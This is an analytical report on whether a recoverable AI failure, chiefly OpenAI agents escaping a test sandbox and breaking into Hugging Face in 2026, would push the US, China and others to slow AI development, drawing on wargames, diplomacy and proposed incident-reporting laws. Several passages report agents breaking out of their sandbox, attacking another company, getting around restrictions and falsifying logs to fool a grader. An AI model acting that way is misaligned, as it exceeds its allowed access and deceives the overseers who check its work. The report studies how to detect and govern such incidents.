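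The bigger problem is that the comparison counts agreements rather than slowdowns. By that measure, Chernobyl counts as a success and Three Mile Island as a failure, even though Three Mile Island was followed by a long gap in new reactor approvals and the Chernobyl conventions didn't require anyone to close a reactor. The 2014 research pause met few of the conditions for a treaty, but it needed only one government willing to stop its own funding. In a race between states, neither side has that kind of control over the other, so the test ban talks are a better guide.

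### Whether these are the wrong comparisons

Some people who worry about AI think all these comparisons are too pessimistic. They argue that politicians could wait for a disaster in the other cases because their own lives weren't clearly at risk, whereas a single AI failure could kill everyone, including the president and the president's family. Leaders who understood this would treat AI like a possible war with a powerful enemy and would act before thousands of people died. They think the best comparison is with the first years after the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details.

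In 1946 the Americans offered to give up their bombs once an international system of control was in place, but the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed before that. Neither side would risk going first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Cuban missile crisis also complicates the argument that shared danger leads states to stop racing. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew they were in as much danger as anyone, but their fear led to a hotline and a partial test ban rather than an end to the arms race.

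A good reply to this is that Cold War leaders could be terrified of nuclear war and still conclude that they were safer with more weapons, because of the deterrence that Tan contrasts with AI. An AI system that nobody can control gives its owner no such protection, so a leader who fully accepted the no-winner argument would have less reason to race than Kennedy or Khrushchev did.

But the objection holds only if leaders see the next failure as a threat to their own lives, and a recoverable failure may make that less likely. If they have just watched engineers shut down a rogue system in a few days, they may put AI back in the same category as reactors and laboratories, where mistakes usually harm other people. The near-miss experiments described earlier also suggest this. A failure would have to look almost unrecoverable to have the effect of the Cuban crisis, and even that effect was limited.

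Others doubt that leaders or voters will become alarmed through reasoning, because most people change their minds about danger when something affects them emotionally. A vivid film, a realistic scenario, or an exercise in which officials have to manage the crisis themselves might have that effect without a real disaster.

### What people choose in crisis exercises

Researchers have run many such exercises about AI. The longest-running published series is *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which players act as the United States, China and leading AI companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Unexpected crises could also dramatically change the course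 of a game. Because these findings rest on what the facilitators noticed, they are more useful for identifying patterns than for estimating how often players slow down.

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested the response to a loss of control more directly. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one scenario four times with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former officials. The participants played the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

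In all four runs, participants wanted to work with China once they knew that the attackers were rogue AI agents. Before they knew, they considered the possibility that China had launched the attack. They would have regarded that as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They thought it would be very hard to prepare for that conflict and seek China's help at the same time. Misjudging the cause in the first week could therefore turn a failure that both countries might have survived into a war.

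They also wanted ways to shut down infected machines, backups for essential services, and a private channel to Beijing that officials would set up before any crisis. The capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues list do not include a pause in AI development. In every run, some participants argued for a plan to keep developing AI quickly so that it could defend against attacks by other AI.

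The exercise does not show that real officials would never pause. It lasted two hours and focused on how to fight the rogue agents, and the scenario ended before anyone had regained control. Nobody had to decide what to build afterwards, which is when a slowdown after a recoverable failure would begin.

RAND's exercise about a race came closer to that choice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs in which China started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then announced that it had reached AGI and asked for the government's support. Participants who already worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who already gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding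 with China.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third exercise, about a pandemic, which was run ten times with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody had accidentally released a virus designed with AI, and governments and other groups were racing to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They most wanted better monitoring to detect outbreaks early, just as the first demand after Chernobyl was for faster warning.

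Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in its first year or so, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Girven describes their purpose as preparation rather than prediction, and running more sessions won't turn them into forecasts. The participants in the loss-of-control exercise advised only an imaginary American president, with no Chinese team to accept or refuse their offers. They also didn't have to deal with an election, an angry company or the real costs of shutting down the power grid.

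The designers' assumptions can also determine the outcome. One player described two games. In the first, the American government was unusually worried about AI and unusually competent, and people won easily after it led an international pause. In the second, the AIs won easily when China had those qualities and the other players behaved much as people expect them to in real life.

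## Did governments slow down after the incidents of 2026?

Governments did not slow AI development in the five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither accepted any limit on how fast it develops AI. OpenAI paused some training, but the best available measure suggests that AI still improved much faster in 2026 than in the years before. But five months is a short time for a government to change course, and some decisions that could slow AI are only weeks or months away.

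### The calls to slow down

In speeches and petitions, support for slowing AI development grew in the summer of 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that urged the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

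Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had long argued for speed. He now said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He also said that OpenAI had helped word the petition and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was blunter, writing in an essay in early September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, left his job the same week and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

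Such warnings are more credible from people whose careers depend on AI than from outside critics, but a company gives up little by asking someone else to impose a slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a "generational leap", on September 3, three days before Pachocki's essay. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, also pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

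A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. This trust dilemma from the game models could explain the release. It explains the lobbying less well, because a compulsory audit would also apply to OpenAI's American rivals.

### How Washington and Beijing answered

Two days after Pachocki's essay, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "then nothing else matters".

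In Tan's model of pre-emption, this certainty about a rival makes evidence of danger a weak deterrent. Bessent's reasoning was much the same, though he was talking about development rather than a final deployment.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a letter asking the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI. Altman suggested that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal. Neither government was interested. On September 14, Trump posted that the only guardrail his country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hinder sound global governance of AI.

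ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) also reports that Trump phoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage, and that Huang put him on speaker. Trump told the crowd that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress, and he dismissed the fear that AI would take over as a "hoax".

When they refused, Trump objected to restraints on American companies, while Guo objected to alarmism and said he wanted international governance. Guo's position leaves China more room to accept some rules later.

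### Why a slowdown looks like a trap from China

Many people in China think that American calls for a slowdown are meant to protect America's lead. ChinaTechNews quotes Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, calling Amodei's letter an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead". Amodei added to this suspicion by repeating, while asking for a shared speed limit, that the United States should not sell China advanced chips.

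Chinese commentators were also suspicious of the planned government talks. Asia Times reports that they thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected more American controls to follow.

This suspicion has some logic to it. In the game models, two equal rivals who slow down equally keep the same chance of winning, but a country that is behind and catching up does not. Suppose China is six months behind the United States and gains one month every quarter. It would draw level in a year and a half, or in three years if both countries halved their speed. A complete freeze would keep the United States ahead for as long as it lasted.

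How close China is to the United States depends on the measure. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on what the two governments discussed, the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan cites Stanford University's AI Index. The best American chatbot led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, which means it would win only about 55 percent of the time. That probably understates the gap, since American companies have stronger unreleased models and, according to Parrack, about nine times as much computing power.

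The distrust is also mutual. The "saviour premium" in Tan's model comes from a state's belief that it would handle powerful AI more safely than its rival. Shengyu Liu, an engineer at the Chinese company DeepSeek, expressed a similar view from the Chinese side when he compared Anthropic getting advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. If people on each side see the other that way, new evidence of danger may make both more eager to be first.

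Chinese safety researchers are very concerned about loss of control, according to Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser quoted by ChinaTechNews. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for more government oversight because he thought AI directly threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. That fear might lead the government to restrain AI at home even without an agreement with the United States. It might equally lead the government to restrict what chatbots tell the public and keep racing.

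### The September agreement

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and made the first joint commitment since the incidents. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two countries promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

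Neither government defined what counts as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both countries' texts, and the Chinese one still calls it AI. The name doesn't matter much, but it isn't a good sign that the two governments described their agreement differently within a day.

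The missing definition of an incident matters more. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Hugging Face attack might not have met that standard, because the victims were private companies, the damage was modest, and for several days nobody at Hugging Face knew whose agents had done it. The two countries could therefore have a working channel and still not use it for the kind of failure that alarmed people in July.

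According to Wang, China wants equal treatment and doesn't want the United States to set the threshold alone. The United States had put Bessent in charge of the channel, while China had not clearly named anyone. The US trade representative said that limits on chip exports were not on the agenda. Wang concludes that such a hotline deals with crashes but does not address the race.

The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control". Three days after the summit, Guo said that China wanted to continue the talks but saw the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*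 (2026).

People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the two sides had simply run out of time and that the specifics would wait until November. That left most of what would make the channel useful undecided. The account's article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists the open questions: which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents a country must report and how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't report one.

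### What the Shenzhen meeting added

The two presidents met again on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. In a speech on November 10, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (summarized in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had named who would staff the channel or described what would follow an alert.

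The meeting's clearest result was about weapons. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved in the decision. He told a television interviewer that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

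The leaders stayed vague about AI more generally. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. This was at least a change of tone from September, when he had said the country needed no guardrail except its president. But on the day he spoke to NBC, he also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

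It is unclear whether the two governments held a session of the AI dialogue in November. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts a conversation during the September trade talks as the first session, and both governments had promised the next one for November. But neither the Chinese account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview mentions a session. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as planned for that month. The day before, experts at an online Brookings event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), had discussed how the two countries were moving forward. Officials could have met privately, or they might count the presidents' own conversation as the session. Most likely, no separate session had taken place by November 24.

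Abiri also points out that the channel starts to work only after something has gone wrong, so he thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would be a small step in that direction, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to delay a model that failed a test.

Three days before the presidents met, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. This was the clearest step either government took after July to slow AI development, and it targeted the rival's development instead of its own. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and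 export controls among the big disputes that remained.

### Europe and the new Congress

The European Union may respond more forcefully. On December 4, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month over their agents' break-ins. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

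Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of losing the European market could make a company more careful, but it wouldn't directly stop training in the United States. Some lawyers also argue that the Act exempts research, which could put the July tests outside the Commission's authority.

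In the United States, the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says strong AI legislation is now much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

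Voters didn't give Congress clear instructions about loss of control. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that many people blame on data centres. Laws about those problems could slow AI as a side effect, for instance by making data centres harder to build, or they could have no effect on its pace.

### How fast AI developed after July

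The table shows how much each step had slowed AI development by early December.

| Step | Date | Effect on pace so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training | July and August | Slowed parts of one company's work for a time |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | September | None |
| Tighter American chip limits | November | Aimed only at China |
| Companies hold back their strongest models | Reported in November | Delays public use, but perhaps not development |
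| European Commission investigations | Possibly December | None yet |
| Democrats take control of Congress | January 2027 | None yet |

OpenAI did pause some of its work, but it kept building and using more powerful models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, a few days before the company released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had probably done most of the work on Astra before July, so the release doesn't prove that the pause was for show. But on September 8, the company revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It also said that it had built an "automated research intern", an AI system that can help with AI research.

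By November, there were also signs of restraint within AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems were fixable. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

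If the companies do stop training, this will be the most important slowdown so far. Keeping a model private protects customers from it, but the company can still use it to build the next one. Keeping models private also wouldn't have prevented the summer's incidents, which all began in tests. Anthropic says that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

The best numbers come from OpenAI, which published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), a record of its models' pretraining loss on the company's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Researchers would normally expect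 the improvement to slow, because each further reduction takes more computing power than the last.

At seven times the old rate, loss improves as much in five months as it used to in almost three years. Even if OpenAI slowed down after July, its rate would have to fall by about 86 percent to return to the earlier pace.

METR's figure can't show whether the incidents had a smaller effect. It covers a period that started months before them, so the average could hide a modest slowdown since July. The figure also covers only one company, and it measures pretraining, whereas the large run OpenAI put on hold was reinforcement learning, a later stage.

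The AI Futures Project, known for its "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts on November 10. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The new forecasts rest mainly on the group's own estimate, not a measurement, of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If the forecasts are right, governments have about a year to define the incident channel and make it useful.

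### Why the companies didn't slow down together

Competition law is one obstacle to a slowdown. On September 18, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). They argued that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more or get a worse product.

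Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit may fail, since making similar speeches doesn't amount to making a deal. But it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the talks that an agreement would require. It doesn't prevent one company from pausing alone, as OpenAI partly did, and it would be much less of a problem if a government ordered everyone to slow down, as the petition's signers asked.

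The financial risk of a slowdown is probably a bigger obstacle than the law. According to Axios, about 40 percent of the American stock market now depends on optimism about AI, and a record third of American wealth is in shares. A president who ordered a slowdown would risk a crash, whereas the summer's incidents did the public almost no harm.

### How much the incidents caused

Much of the response that followed the Hugging Face attack had begun before it. On April 7, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios credits that news with pushing the Trump administration into a new role as the industry's gatekeeper. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. It explained that Claude was writing more than 80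 percent of the company's code and that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight. Both the administration and Anthropic were responding to new AI abilities rather than to a loss of control.

The US-China talks also had earlier origins. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and Fudan University (2026) credited that meeting with bringing the subject into a more practical framework for talks between the two countries. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were already considering whether newly announced consultation channels would prove useful. Reuters first reported the plan for an AI dialogue on July 21, the same day OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so officials must have started planning before then.

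The attack may have had more influence on the incident channel. In September, Bessent named runaway agents among the main risks for the Shenzhen talks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), and an emergency hotline is well suited to that risk.

Wang proposes another cause. That spring, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and saw it was baseless. CNN revealed the episode on September 18, two days before the trade negotiators met and eight days before the governments announced the channel.

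Neither government has connected the two events, and Wang's argument rests on the order of the dates. The American government knew about the mistake long before CNN did, and it had an obvious reason to want a quick way to explain such an error to China. The news story itself is very unlikely to have produced a diplomatic agreement within a week. If Wang is right, the two governments set up the channel partly because they feared an accidental clash between their armies, which is closer to the Cuban missile crisis than to a loss of control.

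The planned European investigations are the official response most directly tied to the incidents, because they concern the break-ins themselves. But the Commission is using powers that took effect on a date legislators had chosen years earlier.

The companies' change of mind also had several causes. Altman linked his to the attack, but Pachocki wrote during a week when OpenAI was announcing a series of breakthroughs, which could have alarmed him even without the attack. Nobody can know what would have happened in 2026 if the agents had stayed in their sandboxes, so any estimate of the attack's separate effect will remain a guess. The attack probably strengthened existing demands and gave them a vivid example.

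### Whether five months is long enough

The record of other technologies suggests that it may be too early to tell whether governments will slow down. Of the three halts described in the previous section, only the American pause in virus research began within five months of the event that prompted it. In December 1954, nine months after the Castle Bravo nuclear test, no slowdown had begun, and one was still some time away.

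Five months without a slowdown should only slightly lower the estimated chance that one will come. As a rough calculation, suppose that in July someone saw a 40 percent chance that governments would impose a slowdown within three years, and thought it equally likely to start in any month. After five months without one, the chance that it will come in the remaining time falls to about 36 percent.

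AI may become very dangerous in less than three years, though. If the 40 percent had been the chance of a slowdown within one year, the same five months without one would lower it to 28 percent. So the delay should worry people who expect AI to become very dangerous in 2027 more than those who expect the danger to grow more slowly.

The five months are better evidence about what a small shock does. A frightening incident that did little damage, along with everything else that happened in 2026, led the United States and China to promise to warn each other, but neither accepted a limit. On September 18, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but still had plenty to talk about, and nothing either government did in the following eleven weeks contradicted them. The summer's attacks are a poor guide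 to how the two governments would react to an incident that killed people or shut down a power grid.

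## What would make a survivable failure lead to a slowdown?

A survivable failure is more likely to slow AI development if governments decide beforehand which events call for a response and what that response will be. For an incident to lead to a slowdown, someone has to detect it and disclose it, people have to agree roughly on its cause, and a government has to decide to act. Rivals then need some assurance that everyone else is slowing down. If each of these five steps independently had a 70 percent chance of success, only about 17 percent of incidents would lead to a slowdown.

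### Detection and disclosure

Companies can't report an incident they haven't noticed, and Anthropic took months to find its earliest break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that officials can't say how often an unreleased model has escaped at a company that didn't report it. Meta later disclosed incidents too. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

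California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", and define the term in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the Hugging Face attack arguably wasn't one. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". That last condition is the hardest to meet when the damage is small. A California official told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

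In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut systems down. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed the bill but now wants California to strengthen the weaker law that replaced it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Under the state laws, a company has to report an incident only if it judges that the incident reveals a greater risk of catastrophe, but outsiders often need the report to make that judgment themselves. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was hurt and the model was unreleased. A company could send a short notice during the emergency and a full account afterwards. Officials would also need powers to investigate,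 because the current laws require companies to provide little more than a date and a brief summary.

A badly designed reporting duty could make detection worse. If a company has to report only what its own risk assessments find, it has a reason to assess less. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for the assessments as well.

### Agreement on the cause

People who accept the same facts may still disagree about what to fix. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* emphasises that people chose to train the models to find security weaknesses, give them a hacking test and remove safeguards. Congressman Ro Khanna blamed reinforcement learning and called for a federal institute to regulate it. The first view mainly supports making tests safer, while the second could affect how companies train every advanced model.

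A detailed investigation could narrow such disagreements. Arnold and Llerena list questions from the researcher Stephen Casper, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the agents had and how hard they were to stop. The outside investigators answered some of these in August, but under terms that needed OpenAI's agreement. American air-crash investigators don't need an airline's permission to examine its safeguards. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) uses their work as one of its models for handling AI incidents.

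*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends "blameless" reviews, in which staff can describe their mistakes without fear of punishment. This is in tension with proposals to make companies liable for failures, since a company that expects a large penalty has more reason to hide what went wrong. A law could reduce this tension by punishing concealment much more heavily than the failure itself.

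A broader objection is that a polarised public may not agree on what happened, however good the investigation. Political groups follow different news sources and distrust one another's experts. They also fear different things from AI, such as unemployment, surveillance or extinction, so an incident that alarms one group may seem irrelevant to another.

The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 confirmed a fear that most Americans shared, but it made them speed up. Congress spent heavily on education, and the National Science Foundation's budget tripled by 1959. Agreement that an event is alarming can therefore help supporters of a race as much as its opponents.

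### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is an event or test result that people have agreed in advance will lead to a particular response. Before an incident, nobody knows whose system will fail, so companies and governments have less reason to shape the rule in their own favour. Agreeing on a trigger also partly addresses Gwern's objection that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than a fact. People don't have to agree that an event foreshadows disaster if they have already agreed that it requires a pause. A rule also stays as strict after a lucky escape, whereas the people in the near-miss experiments relaxed.

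*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how this could work inside an AI project. The project would define "tripwire" capabilities. If a system reached one, the project would stop development or deployment until effective safeguards were in place. Any worried staff member could start a short halt, which one designated person would carry out, and longer halts would need approval from more senior people. Before training resumed, technical staff would have to present the board with a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk was tolerable.

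Under a tripwire, the system would stay off until someone had made a safety case for turning it back on, so it would also stay off if nobody could decide. At OpenAI in June, by contrast, the test continued unless someone decided to stop it, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to.

The incident-regime proposal would apply a similar idea nationally. Companies would specify in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The agency would contain the incident and then strengthen defences against the next. A government could also tie responses to the Institute for Security and Technology's severity levels, for example a pause at Level 3, while people can still correct course.

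Companies' voluntary promises to pause have been weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's promise to delay or pause development "in the worst case" for giving no explicit threshold. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain red lines. A law that applied to every company would make such promises harder to drop, at least within one country.

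### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most prominent American attempt at such a law is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. The department could then order the company to restrict or shut down the system. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The company could appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

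The table compares the bill's reporting thresholds with the July attack on Hugging Face. Each threshold applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, in order to find its flaws.)

| Covered incident | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage | No deaths, and no known damage on that scale |
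| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down | None known |
| A system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Arguable, since agents falsified logs to fool a grader |
| A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend | Probably, since agents attacked another company and got around restrictions |

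The attack would probably have met the last threshold if it had happened outside a test. The main obstacle is the bill's exemption for testing. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents had reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exemption covered the whole run. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concludes that the attack would "probably not" trigger the bill as written.

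The bill may also not cover the models involved, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and nearly all the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. A covered system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop and have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test, read literally, could exclude a popular product during its first year on sale, since it would have earned nothing the year before. The department could correct some of this, because the bill directs it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems.

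So OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the July attack even if the bill had been law. The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so its sponsors weren't responding to the public case when they wrote the exemption. They could narrow the exemption by borrowing the states' wording, which excludes only tests designed to elicit the behaviour in question. ExploitGym tested hacking, but OpenAI hadn't designed it to elicit an attack on a real company.

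At the end of November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, but he will have more influence in January, when he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority.

As introduced, a competing bill on advanced AI would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting requirements. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules. Without that change, the bill could make it harder for states to close the gaps exposed in July.

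Even a corrected Kill Switch Act would do little to slow a race. An incident would allow the department to act but not require it to, so officials would still have to decide during a crisis. The responses the bill lists mostly concern running a system and giving people access to it, so a company could obey an order to shut down one model and keep training the next.

The American government has already shown that it can restrict AI quickly without such a law. On June 12 it told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. They had limited who could use the models but hadn't stopped Anthropic from developing new ones.

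### What a rival would need to see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that even a government that wanted to pause might refuse without proof that its rivals had paused too. The US-China incident channel lets the two governments talk but gives neither a way to check what the other is doing.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a hypothetical verified pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Companies can train models only in audited clusters, and researchers have to work openly. Each country would therefore need evidence that the other's chips matched its declaration and weren't being used to train a more capable system. It would also need some confidence that the other hadn't left any large clusters off the list, which is probably the hardest part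 to prove. Whistleblowers could help with that, if an agreement could protect them from their own governments.

Many of the best technical tools for these checks don't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for them. Inspections could allow a pause to start sooner, but only if each country let the other's inspectors into its most sensitive buildings. Khrushchev mostly refused to admit foreign inspectors to check for nuclear tests.

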